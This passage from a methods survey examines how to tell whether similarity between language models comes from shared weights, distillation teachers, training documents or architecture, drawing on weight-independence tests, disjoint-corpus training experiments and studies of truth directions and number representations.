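A lineage table has one row per model and one column for each channel through which a model can inherit. Architecture also gets a column because, although it is not an ancestor, it is a competing explanation for similarity. The entries come from developers' technical reports and the descriptions they publish with the weights. The entries below mostly follow Vicidomini's study of truth directions, which relies on what Meta and Google have reported about their own models. Pruning removes layers or units from a trained model, so the smaller model starts with part of the larger one's weights.

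| Base model | Starting weights | Teacher in pretraining | Documents | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion weights (Meta) | Pruned from Llama 3.1 | A larger Llama model | Not public | Llama |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights (Google) | No ancestor reported | A larger model's predictions | Not public | Gemma 2 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights (Allen Institute for AI) | Random | None | Dolma, a public corpus | OLMo 2 |
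| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | Random | None | SlimPajama, a public corpus | Llama |

The experimenter then compares the rows in pairs. The two Llama 3.2 models share their starting weights and teacher, and probably their documents. TinyLlama has Llama's architecture but none of its weights. OLMo 2 and TinyLlama share neither weights nor a teacher, but they probably share some documents, because Dolma and SlimPajama both draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For any pair that includes Llama 3.2 or Gemma 2, the experimenter should record the document overlap as unknown, because counting it as zero would bias the result towards convergence.

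A chat version needs its own row because it inherits everything in its base model's row and adds whatever its developer used for post-training, which may include answers generated by another company's model. An assistant built from OLMo 2 may therefore have a teacher even though the base model has none.

Missing lineage information can change what a result means. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares how models arrange emotions, and finds that a Llama 3.1 model and a Llama 3.2 model look like one model at two sizes. It describes the two as sharing an architectural lineage but trained at different times on different data mixtures, and treats their match as its strongest evidence that emotion geometry follows "family identity", meaning architecture, data and training pipeline together. But Meta pruned the small Llama 3.2 models from Llama 3.1, so inherited weights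 are a simpler explanation for the match.

For most released models, the available documents don't contain enough information to fill in the table. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent. Documentation can also be wrong. In September 2024, Reflection-70B was presented as a breakthrough fine-tune, but its claims were discredited after volunteers compared its weights with those of other models.

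### Testing weights for a common start

Weights can show whether two models share a lineage when documentation does not. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models began from independent random weights. The tests rely on the fact that the hidden units inside a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no special relation to unit 17 in another that began from separate random weights. But if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the two units still resemble each other, because fine-tuning adjusts units without reordering them.

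The basic test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, for example with a cosine.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the first model at random and measure again. Do this T times.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to the second model as the original was. The p-value is (1 + count) / (T + 1).

With 99 shuffles and a count of zero, the p-value is 1/100. It is exact as long as training treats all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do. Very small p-values require a very large number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also built a faster version. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairing recovers the original order.

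Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, 12 fine-tuned from Llama 2 and nine trained independently. All 69 related pairs got extremely small p-values. The tests still detected the relationship in Llemma, whose developers trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. A further test compares activations and works between models of different sizes. It does not give exact p-values, but its output on 141 independent pairs was close to uniform between 0 and 1, as p-values for independent models should be. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 the layers of the small Llama 3.2 models came from. This confirms the pruning entry in the table without relying on Meta's account.

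These tests use a narrow definition of independence. Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random, so they count two models as independent if they began from different random weights, even if both trained on the same documents or one learned from the other's outputs. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses the same definition. In tests on small networks and GPT-2, its weight-based score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from unrelated models, but it classified distilled models as unrelated. This definition is useful for settling who owns a set of weights. For a study of convergence, however, a finding of independence rules out only shared starting weights. Two models distilled from the same teacher can pass the test and still share a refusal feature because the teacher had it. Detecting a teacher requires evidence from outputs,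 as in the audit of DeepSeek-R1's descendants.

### A lineage hypothesis tested on 14 models

Vicidomini used released models to test a lineage hypothesis and registered the prediction before running the comparison. The 14 models have 3 billion weights or fewer and come from six families: five Qwen2.5 models, two Llama 3.2 models grouped with TinyLlama, two Gemma 2 models, two of IBM's Granite models, Microsoft's Phi-2, and OLMo 2.

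The study examined factual truth as the feature, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It recorded activations at the final full stop, which is the same in both sentences. The truth direction is the dominant direction in the differences between the true and false versions' activations. Vicidomini computed a separate truth direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language or an athlete's position, from 60 pairs of sentences each. The 528 cosines between these directions describe how one model arranges the kinds of fact. Agreement between two models is the Mantel correlation between their sets of cosines, corrected for noise. The main analysis left out any kind of fact that either model had barely learned, because the truth direction for such facts is mostly noise.

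Agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models, averaging 0.798 and ranging from 0.488 to 0.983. It was close to zero in an early layer, so shared vocabulary in the test sentences does not explain it. Agreement averaged 0.861 for pairs within a family and 0.786 for pairs across families. Vicidomini puts the difference at 0.076 (standard error 0.020) and concludes that most of the arrangement is common to all families and a small part is specific to each.

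The family effect is hard to interpret as an effect of lineage. Ten of the 15 pairs within a family are pairs of Qwen models, and the total is 15 only if TinyLlama counts as a Llama model, although it shares Llama's architecture but not its weights. Agreement also varies between assistants and the base models whose weights they inherit. Qwen's 3-billion-parameter assistant agrees with its base model at 0.983, while Gemma's assistant agrees with its base at 0.882. If the standard error treats the 91 pairs as independent observations, it is too small, because each model appears in 13 of them.

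The registered hypothesis was that models share the arrangement because they share a distillation lineage. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 were the distilled families, and TinyLlama and OLMo 2 were the models without a teacher. Vicidomini ranked all 14 models by their average agreement with the other 13:

| Model | Distilled? | Average agreement | Rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | No | 0.817 | 5 |
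| OLMo 2, 1 billion | No | 0.804 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Yes | 0.789 | 9 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Yes | 0.779 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Yes | 0.761 | 13 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion, chat-tuned | Yes | 0.670 | 14 |

Vicidomini concluded that the data do not support the hypothesis. This conclusion is sound in one respect. A teacher is not necessary for the arrangement, because two models without a teacher have it, and a single counterexample would be enough. The evidence from OLMo 2 is a little weaker than that from TinyLlama, since only 13 of the 33 kinds of fact passed the knowledge filter for OLMo 2, leaving at most 78 cosines per comparison.

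The ranking cannot show whether distillation makes models more alike. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 learned from different teachers at different companies, so distillation gives the two families no common ancestor. A shared teacher should raise agreement among its own students but leave their agreement with other models roughly unchanged, so an average over 13 mostly unrelated models would barely rise. A direct test would compare pairs of students that share a teacher with pairs that are equally similar in size and design but have no teacher in common.

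Other problems come from using models that someone else built. Only two models in the comparison had no teacher. The test excludes eight of the 14 models, including the four that rank highest, because it doesn't classify them as distilled or not. Models were not randomly assigned to distillation, and the companies that distilled also chose their own corpus, size and architecture. Shared web documents could have produced the whole pattern, since the two models without a teacher were also trained on web text.

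Vicidomini considers the comparison between TinyLlama and the smaller Llama 3.2 the cleanest. The two models have the same architecture and nearly the same size. In both, a linear classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones has a 0.831 probability of ranking a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Vicidomini infers that distillation "leaves no measurable trace on this property".

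The classifier's score measures how easily truth can be read inside one model. Two models can match on this score and still differ in how they arrange kinds of truth, which is what cross-model agreement measures. One of the Granite models, with a different design, scores 0.832, so a match here is not a sign of similar internals. With 250 pairs of sentences, the sampling error of such a score is about 0.022, so the match to three decimals between TinyLlama and the Llama model is a coincidence. When the classifier can use only the single truth direction, these two models score 0.748 and 0.690. They also differ in depth as well as history, since TinyLlama has 22 layers and the Llama model has 16.

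### Architecture against data and developer

Other studies have asked which shared factor best predicts similarity between released models, and they disagree about architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Google's FLAN-T5-base. The first three compute a word's activations from only that word and the words before it, while FLAN-T5's encoder also uses the words after it. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 between the first three models and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit concluded that, by CKA, architecture predicted alignment better than developer or data source did.

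CKA is a poor basis for that conclusion here. Cárdenas Piepereit could compute an untrained baseline for only one pair, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. The untrained versions scored 0.81 to 0.82 on CKA, while the trained models scored 0.013 to 0.015. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few activations with very large values and prefers a measure based on nearest neighbours, on which the trained models scored higher than the untrained ones. On that measure, scores for pairs among the first three models (0.19 to 0.43) overlap with scores for pairs that include FLAN-T5 (0.10 to 0.40), and Cárdenas Piepereit calls the evidence inconclusive.

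The four models also come from four companies, so the study cannot estimate the effect of sharing a developer. Only FLAN-T5 has a different architecture from the others, so the study cannot separate the effect of architecture from the effects of FLAN-T5's other peculiarities, including its age and training objective.

The same study also tested whether one model can use another's activations. A small trained network translated activations between models. Among the first three models, the translated activations were closest to the right question out of 20 in 45 to 50% of cases. For FLAN-T5 the rate was 5%, the same as chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted translated activations into the receiving model while it wrote an answer. This pulled the text towards the original question in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, against none for a control. It had no effect in either pair where Mistral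 was the receiving model. All three pairs had the same broad architecture, so something else must explain the two failures, such as model size or the compressed format in which Mistral ran.

Gabriel and colleagues compared four transformers, from the Qwen, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo families, and Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model. Transformers can look back at any earlier word, whereas a state-space model compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. The researchers gave all five models 200 short texts and reduced each model's final-layer activations to 100 dimensions. They then rotated each model's set of points towards the average of all five, recomputed the average, and repeated until it settled, so no single model served as the reference. They held out a fifth of the texts at a time and checked whether each held-out text's position in one model was closest to the position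 of the same text in another. This was true 91% of the time on average, and 93% on a second set of 200 texts, with chance at 3%.

A rotation cannot stretch a space, so this is a strict test, and Mamba passed it along with the transformers. This kind of similarity therefore does not require attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back at earlier text. But the result covers only the final layer. In the middle layers, where researchers usually look for refusal, rotations found the right text only 26 to 40% of the time, compared with 56 to 67% for unrestricted linear maps. Every model's final layer has to predict the next word, so this shared task may force agreement there. The space also worked poorly for mathematical expressions, where accuracy was 30% and chance was 10%, and the researchers wrote all the test texts themselves.

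Architecture mattered more when the measure was how often two models agree on a text's nearest neighbour. All four pairs that included Mamba scored below all six pairs of transformers. The Mamba pairs averaged 0.230 on the first set of texts and 0.306 on the second, while the transformer pairs averaged 0.388 and 0.474.

Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, found the opposite with a much larger sample of 43 models from ten families. Seven of the families are transformers, two are state-space models and one is a recurrent network. The researchers used 7,700 artificial sentences that vary in 12 properties, such as the number of the subject or the type of relative clause. For every layer of every model, they estimated how much each property contributes to the distances between sentences. The resulting profile is the model's linguistic signature.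 They then used known facts about the models to predict how far apart two models' signatures are. Release date was the strongest predictor, followed by family. Size, depth and the amount of training text contributed less, and architecture class contributed little.

That result does not rule out an effect of architecture, because the predictors overlap. Two models from one family belong to the same class of architecture, so the family variable absorbs part of any effect the class has. Jalouzot and colleagues chose release date as a proxy for general progress, including design choices that tend to change together. But newer models are also trained on newer web text and far more of it, from about 10 billion tokens for GPT-2 to 36 trillion for Qwen3.

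Shared documents may also explain one of their examples. They show a layer of Pythia-6.9B whose closest match in another family is a layer of Mamba-790M, and whose most distant match is in Qwen3-4B, a transformer closer to Pythia in size. They present this as a case where neither architecture nor scale determines the signature. But the developers of Pythia and Mamba both trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so shared documents are an equally good explanation. In the nearest-neighbour comparison by Gabriel and colleagues, however, Pythia matched three transformers trained on other corpora better than it matched Mamba. The two studies used different measures, layers and texts, any of which could explain the different results.

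### Why the factors stay entangled

The difficulty is easier to see in a simple model of similarity. Suppose each shared factor adds a fixed amount to a pair's score:

similarity = floor + w·W + t·T + d·D + a·A + c·C.

Here W, T, D, A and C equal 1 if the pair shares starting weights, a teacher, documents, an architecture or a developer, and 0 if not. The small letters are the amounts that each factor adds. Estimating one of them requires pairs that differ in that factor and match on the others, which released models rarely provide. Two models from one developer usually have similar corpora and designs, so D, A and C tend to be 1 together or 0 together, and only the sum d + a + c can be estimated. In an invented example, pairs from one developer score 0.86 and all other pairs 0.79. The extra 0.07 could come entirely from documents, entirely from architecture, or from any mixture. Adding more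 models with the same pattern would make the estimate of 0.07 more precise but would not show how to divide it among the factors.

Released models are better at refuting claims that a factor is necessary. A feature that appears in a model trained without a teacher does not need a teacher, and one that appears in Mamba does not need attention. An experimenter can look for such counterexamples in each column of the lineage table and use the weight tests to help confirm that they are real.

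The documents column is the hardest because web data overlaps. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* avoids this problem by comparing language models with image models, which have very little training data in common. This helps with features of the visible world, such as the relation between cats and dogs, but not with behaviours such as declining a request, which have no counterpart in image models.

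A well-chosen pair of released models can sometimes isolate one factor. Pythia and Mamba share a training corpus but differ in architecture, so their conflicting results are worth retesting with one measure and one set of texts. Isolating the effect of the training documents would require two models with the same architecture, developer and training recipe, but no training documents in common. Companies have little reason to release such a pair, so researchers have to train it themselves.

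## Training from scratch on disjoint and deliberately different corpora

A researcher who trains both models can choose each one's training texts while keeping the architecture, tokenizer and training recipe the same. If the corpora are disjoint, shared documents cannot explain similarities between the models, as they might in comparisons of released models. Each additional corpus or seed requires another full training run, so the models are usually small. They are also base models, which do not decline requests the way an assistant does. These experiments are therefore most informative about features learned in pretraining, such as those for numbers, places and speech sounds.

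### Preparing the corpora

Most of the work goes into making the two corpora as separate as they appear to be. A workable order is:

1. Choose the unit of the split, and send whole websites, books or authors to one side.
2. Remove near-duplicates that sit on both sides.
3. Screen out text that language models wrote.
4. Fix one tokenizer, one architecture and one training budget for all runs.
5. Train several seeds on each corpus, with a different seed for every model.
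6. Test the finished models for leaks between the corpora.

Splitting a corpus by page or paragraph puts parts of the same novel in both training sets, so both models learn the same characters and phrases.

Near-duplicates are common on the web, where the same news agency story or software licence appears on thousands of sites. The usual way to find them is to cut each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compare the two sets of runs:

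resemblance(A, B) = (runs in both A and B) / (runs in A or B).

Two copies of a 304-word article that differ in one word near the middle each contain 300 five-word runs. They share 295 of the 305 distinct runs, a resemblance of 0.97, so a threshold of 0.8 catches them. Two 1,000-word articles that share a 50-word quotation have only 46 runs in common, a resemblance of 0.02, so the same threshold misses them. An experimenter who cares about quotations also has to search for long exact matches. Assigning each cluster of duplicates to a single corpus loses less text than deleting the cluster.

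If both corpora contain text written by the same chatbot, the two new models can learn from a common source even when they share no document. The simplest screen is to keep only text collected before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which contains little chatbot writing. The screen has to use the collection date, since a page with an old date can contain new text. Automatic detectors make too many mistakes to certify a corpus as free of model-written text, but they can give a rough idea of how much remains. Quality filters also need checking, because using one classifier to pick the pages for both corpora gives them the same selection bias.

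A tokenizer trained only on corpus A favors A, because it gives A's common words a single token each and splits B's words into fragments. Training it on an equal mixture of both corpora is fairer, and having the models read raw bytes avoids the problem but makes sequences longer. The control pair, in which both models train on the same documents, should use as many tokens per model as the disjoint pair. If the disjoint models train on fewer tokens, their results will be noisier, and the noise can be mistaken for an effect of shared documents.

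The number of seeds per corpus limits how small a p-value a test can produce. Suppose the experimenter compares the average similarity of same-corpus pairs with that of cross-corpus pairs, and tests the gap by shuffling which models count as trained on which corpus. With three seeds on each of two corpora, the six models can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four seeds per corpus, there are 35 ways and the smallest p-value is 0.029. Significance at the usual 0.05 level therefore requires at least four seeds per corpus with this test, although three is more common.

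The leak test needs documents from each source that were held out of both models' training. The model trained on B should predict A's training documents no better than it predicts held-out documents from A's source. If it does better, some of A's text has leaked into its training data.

### What each kind of split removes

An overlap experiment varies the share of documents that two models have in common. If each model reads N tokens and they share a fraction α of them, the experiment needs (2 − α)N distinct tokens. For N = 10 billion, that is 20 billion tokens at zero overlap and 10 billion at full overlap. Testing several values of α shows how quickly the models' similarity rises with shared text. The slope can also be used to estimate the effect of shared documents that the clean-up missed. If similarity rises by 0.07 between no overlap and full overlap, a leftover overlap of 2% should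 raise it by about 0.0014. This estimate assumes that the leftover documents are typical, so it doesn't apply to a text that survives in hundreds of copies.

When a web crawl is split at random into two halves that share no documents, models trained on each half still learn from almost the same statistics. If "dog" appears near "bark" in 10,000 documents, about 5,000 of them go to each half, give or take 50, so the association is about equally common in both. A fact mentioned in only four documents has a one in eight chance of ending up entirely in one half. A random split can therefore remove rare content from one half, but it barely changes common patterns. In the idealized case that Huh and colleagues worked out, two random halves should produce the same representation.

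High similarity after a random split is therefore expected under either explanation, though it shows that the models are not alike merely because they memorized the same pages. To separate similarity caused by the world from similarity caused by the habits of web writers, the experimenter has to train the models on text from different sources.

| How the sources differ | What the models still have in common | Main difficulty |
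|---|---|---|
| Period (for example, text from before 1930 against recent text) | The physical world, human concerns, an older form of the same language | Less old text exists, scanning adds errors, and modern corpora contain reprints and quotations |
| Language | The world, translated books, international news | Test inputs have to be translations, and the tokenizer may favour one language |
| Genre (for example, fiction against reference works) | Language and period | A model may never have met the topic under test |
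| Licence (openly licensed text against a general crawl) | Language and period, and probably many documents | Wikipedia and public code tend to be in both, so this is often only partial overlap |
| Invented world | Language, and whatever produced the text | If one language model wrote both worlds, it is a common teacher |

A lower score between models trained on different sources may only mean that one model never learned the feature well. Researchers should therefore check that each model passes a test of the feature on its own before comparing the two.

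Choosing test inputs is also difficult when the corpora differ, because sentences from one source resemble one model's training data but not the other's. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that how similar two vision models look depends on the images used to compare them, and that the training objective largely determines how well the result carries over to other images. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled data, carried over better than those among image classifiers. This is mildly encouraging because language models also learn from unlabelled data, but vision models are only an analogy for them. The safe procedure is to use test texts resembling each corpus and a third set resembling neither, and to report the three scores separately.

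### How much similarity remains at zero overlap

*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* tests the effect of shared documents most directly, by varying the overlap in training data and in tasks. Greater overlap in either was associated with higher similarity in many settings, with clear evidence for classifiers and "weaker trends in language generation experiments". An earlier version of the study gives details for small models. It split a text corpus into 80 equal blocks and randomly assigned them to two training sets, varying the overlap from 0 to 1 while keeping the size of each set constant. The text models were small GPT-style networks trained on Shakespeare or TinyStories with six seeds, compared with ten for the image models.

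The researchers fitted a straight line to CKA against overlap. The two ends of those lines are:

| Models and test data | CKA at zero overlap | CKA at full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Image classifiers, TinyImageNet photographs | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-style models trained on Shakespeare, tested on Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| The same models, tested on TinyStories | 0.79 | 0.84 |
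| The same models, tested on Wikipedia text | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Two language models trained on no common blocks of Shakespeare were nearly as similar as two trained on the same blocks. Sharing all the text raised their similarity by 0.05 to 0.07. Individual pairs varied widely around the fitted lines, which explained between 19% and 53% of the variation for the text models.

The share of similarity that remained after the corpus was split depends on the baseline subtracted from the CKA scores. With a baseline of 0, the share for Shakespeare is 0.80/0.87, or 92%. With a baseline of 0.70, it is 0.10/0.17, or 59%. Since CKA between untrained language models can be high, 92% is probably too high. The Shakespeare result also comes from two halves of one author's works, which are about as similar as disjoint corpora can be. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, so models trained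 on disjoint parts of it still learn from a common teacher.

Another experiment in the earlier version comes closer to changing the source. Each model trained on a mixture of up to three corpora, and the researchers varied how many corpora two models shared. On text from corpora that neither model had trained on, the fitted CKA was 0.58 for models with no shared corpus. That is well below the 0.78 for models trained on disjoint halves of Shakespeare and compared on Wikipedia text, as expected if a common source matters more than common documents. The comparison is loose because the test texts and training sets differ. The fits are also rough, and one reaches 1.03 at full overlap even though CKA cannot exceed 1.

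The researchers summarized their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the CKA score. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap, and 0.747 when both rose together. These figures don't show that task matters more than data for language models, because the 0.566 comes entirely from image classifiers. Those classifiers were trained on identical synthetic pictures to label different things about them, and their fitted CKA went from about 0.01 with no common task to 0.65 with the same task. Language models that predict the next word all have the same task, and what the study calls task overlap for text is the number of common corpora, which is a form of data overlap. Mutual information also measures how closely CKA follows overlap, not how much CKA changes. On CIFAR-100 the fitted line explained 98% of the variation,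 yet CKA changed by only 0.12.

### Which statistics a feature needs

Researchers can also damage one statistical pattern in the text, rather than remove documents, and see whether the feature still forms. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for numbers in *Convergent Evolution*, training models with about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token and therefore its own vector in the model's input layer.

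They looked for periodic structure in those 1,000 vectors. If x(n) is the vector for the number n, the strength of a pattern that repeats every T numbers is the squared length of

F(1/T) = (1/√1000) · Σ x(n) · exp(−2πi n/T),

summed over all n. A pattern with period 10 means that something in the vectors rises and falls with the last digit. Every model they examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The list includes GPT-2, Llama 3 and 4, DeepSeek-V3, several models that are not transformers, and word vectors from before the era of large language models. The plain frequency with which each number occurs in the training text has the same spikes, with no model involved at all.

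A stricter test asks whether a linear classifier can read off the remainder when n is divided by T, such as the last digit for T = 10. Fu and colleagues scored it with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

For last digits, a κ of 85% means an accuracy of about 87%, and a κ of 0 means one in ten.

Fu and colleagues proved that a spike at period 10 is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to separate numbers by last digit. Their example represents each number n by a single coordinate, x(n) = A·(last digit) + B·(number of whole tens). With A = 5 and B = 0.03, 47 maps to 35.12 and 987 to 37.94. Both fall in the band for last digit 7, and a linear classifier separates the ten digits perfectly. With B = 31, 47 maps to 159 and 51 to 160, so numbers with different last digits are interleaved and a linear classifier barely beats guessing. The spike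 is the same in both cases because changing B shifts the average position of every last digit by the same amount.

The researchers trained the same transformer on the same text, removing one kind of information each time. In some runs they altered the numbers in the text. In others they left the text unchanged and limited the model's attention to a segment or a short window.

| Training condition | κ for the last digit (%) |
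|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers in each segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number in each segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Each document's numbers replaced with a sequence from elsewhere | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced with a random draw that keeps overall frequencies | Chance |

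The periodic spikes persisted in every row, but the last digit became harder to read as the information shrank. How readable it was depended on both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby, since a model that never saw two numbers together still reached 45.0. The difference affected later learning, as the model trained on the original text learned long addition markedly faster than the one trained on random draws. Even on the original text, some remainders were much easier to read than others, with κ at 96.1% for odd and even, 63.5% for division by 5, 34.9% for division by 4, and close to chance for 3, 7 and 9.

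Architecture also affected scores on the stricter test. A transformer and two designs that carry a running memory instead of looking back at earlier words, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between 69.7 and 85.4 for the last digit under two training algorithms. An LSTM, an older memory-based network, scored at chance after training on the same text, although it had a stronger spike at period 10 than the transformer. Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input on to the next, raised its κ to 85 for odd versus even and to 39 for the last digit.

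Every run in the experiment used the same FineWeb-Edu text, so "convergent" here means only that different designs found the same structure in the same data. The results still help predict what would happen with disjoint corpora. Any large random half of a crawl keeps the frequencies of numbers and the words around them, so both the spikes and the readable digits should survive a random split. The spikes should also survive a change of source wherever people write numbers in base 10 with similar preferences for round figures. An experimenter who measured only the spikes would find them in every pair of models and learn almost nothing, because a table of word counts has them too.

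Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only addition, which removes natural language as a common source. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into groups of three, so each group of the answer is a sum that wraps around at 1,000. For instance, 456 + 787 gives 243 with 1 to carry. Models trained with either algorithm developed the same spikes and near-perfect last digits. When all sums stayed below 1,000, nothing wrapped around, and the result changed with the algorithm and the seed. The base also mattered. Six-digit addition in base 10 gave readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10, base 15 gave them for 3, 5 and 15, and base 16 gave none. These models shared no text with the language models and still developed a similar feature, which is better evidence for convergence than the web-text runs. The feature reflects how people write numbers and how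 the tokenizer splits them more than it reflects the quantities themselves.

### Different data about the same world

The effects of shared documents are easier to separate from those of a shared world when the world is small enough to write down in full. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) uses as its world a map of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants each. Its models are trained on numeric city codes and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between city 0865 and city 4879, without the cities' names or coordinates. The seven tasks cover distance, angle, compass direction, triangle area, perimeter, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two line segments cross. Two models trained on different tasks share no training examples, but all their data come from the same map.

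Models trained on a single task mostly learned the map, meaning that linear regression could recover each city's position from their activations. The shape of the representation differed by task, with threads for distance and a smooth sheet for angle. Similarity varied considerably even between seeds trained on the same task. Training on two tasks made models much more alike, even when they had no task in common. Models trained on two or three tasks with no overlap had an average CKA of about 0.85 in the middle and later layers. Models could learn the crossing task only alongside another task, and any other task sufficed.

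This supports one of the pressures that Huh and colleagues proposed, that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. It also clearly shows similarity without shared documents. The map may not be the cause, though, because the models had the same code numbers, question format and architecture. A useful control would add a second world in which the same codes have shuffled coordinates. If models from the two worlds also scored 0.85, the format would explain the similarity, whereas a much lower score would mean the map does. The researchers limit their claim to task diversity because they did not compare architectures.

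The study also used Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean. The researchers took a model trained on all seven tasks and taught it about Atlantis through one task at a time. The model could use the new cities in the other tasks after learning them through angles, but not after learning them through distances. New knowledge tended to spread poorly from tasks that had produced unusual representations when trained alone, even though this model had learned all seven together. When the researchers taught Atlantis through distance and a second task, the result was worse than with the better of the two tasks alone. A model trained on Atlantis from the start placed the cities correctly, so their unusual location did not cause these failures.

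Two models can arrange their existing knowledge alike and still differ in where they put new knowledge, which a single CKA score between the finished models would miss. A further test of similarity is to teach both models the same invented facts, which cannot have leaked from any corpus, and check whether the facts spread in the same way.

### Ceilings and floors from trained models

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a speech-recognition model keeps traces of a language it has stopped using, as some adopted children seem to. The researchers trained models on German, French or English, and switched some of them to another language partway through. To compare two models, they ran the same 500 held-out recordings through both, ranked every pair of recordings by how similarly each model represented them, and correlated the two rankings.

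The ceiling was the similarity between models that learned the same language with different seeds, and the floor was the similarity between models that learned different languages. When a model is switched from one language to another, its position between the two shows how much of its first language remains. After 4,000 updates in French, a German-trained model recognised 25.9% of German word pieces, barely more than the 25.4% recognised by a model that ignored the sound. Its internal similarity to German models still levelled off at 8.3% above the floor, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% to 13.7%.

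Two details of the result carry over to language models. Almost the whole trace was in the first four of 12 layers, so averaging over all layers would have shrunk an 8% trace to less than 3%. A control model that had started with English, a relative of German, also showed a 6.3% trace when tested on German. The two intervals overlap, so similarity alone could not distinguish early exposure to German from early exposure to a related language. Plantinga and colleagues distinguished them by having the models relearn the lost language. Models with early exposure relearned it 14% faster than models without it, and also faster than models that had started with a related language. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never learned the first language. A lineage study also needs a control model whose history includes something close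 to the suspected ancestor but not the ancestor itself.

Plantinga and colleagues were right to use pairs of models trained on different languages as their baseline, because they were asking what one particular training history adds. A study of convergence has to measure the similarity between such models, which reflects both what they learn from speech in general and the effects of a common design. Subtracting that similarity would remove the convergent part, so a convergence study needs a baseline of untrained models.

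Such similarity floors also depend on the training objective. *How Familiar Does That Sound?* (2021) compared small speech models trained on languages such as Russian, Polish, Bulgarian and German under three objectives. CKA between models of different languages was 0.62 to 0.76 under two of them. It was 0.17 to 0.27 under the third, a contrastive objective that trains a model to tell matching items from mismatched ones. An experimenter who changed the objective along with the corpus could mistake the effect of the objective for an effect of language.

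The ceiling is unstable too, because it depends on the size of the models and how long they have trained. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models with 14 to 410 million weights from PolyPythia, a family with ten independently trained copies of each size. They used five of the ten seeds and measured how far apart the copies' next-word probabilities were on 4,662 tokens of text. The copies went through four phases:

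- Up to about step 16, all outputs are close to uniform and the copies barely change.
- Between steps 16 and 256, the copies quickly become more alike, as each learns how frequent every word is.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they move apart again, as each begins to use context in its own way.
- After step 2,000, they slowly come back together. Larger models do so faster, and the smallest never do.

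Every copy kept getting better at predicting text during training. Copies with different seeds ended up making similar predictions for frequent words and grammatical words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words differed more at the end of training than at the start.

Two small models trained on disjoint corpora could therefore disagree only because models of that size disagree on any corpus. The experimenter has to measure the ceiling at the same size and number of steps as the main comparison. Stopping early would overstate the agreement, since models at step 256 agree mainly because they have the same word frequencies, which a random split preserves. Features that depend on rare content will have the lowest ceiling and need the most seeds. These measurements cover only outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that close outputs do not guarantee similar internals. The phases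 that Fehlauer and colleagues described are a reason to measure activations at several checkpoints, but they do not show that activations go through the same phases.

### Using models that already exist

Some of the training runs a new experiment needs may already be available. PolyPythia includes models at five small sizes trained with different random seeds, and the similarity between them can serve as a ceiling for each size. Fu and colleagues have published their number models, which vary in architecture and training text but share a tokenizer. Released models trained only on text from one period, in one language or under open licenses could serve as one side of a comparison between different sources.

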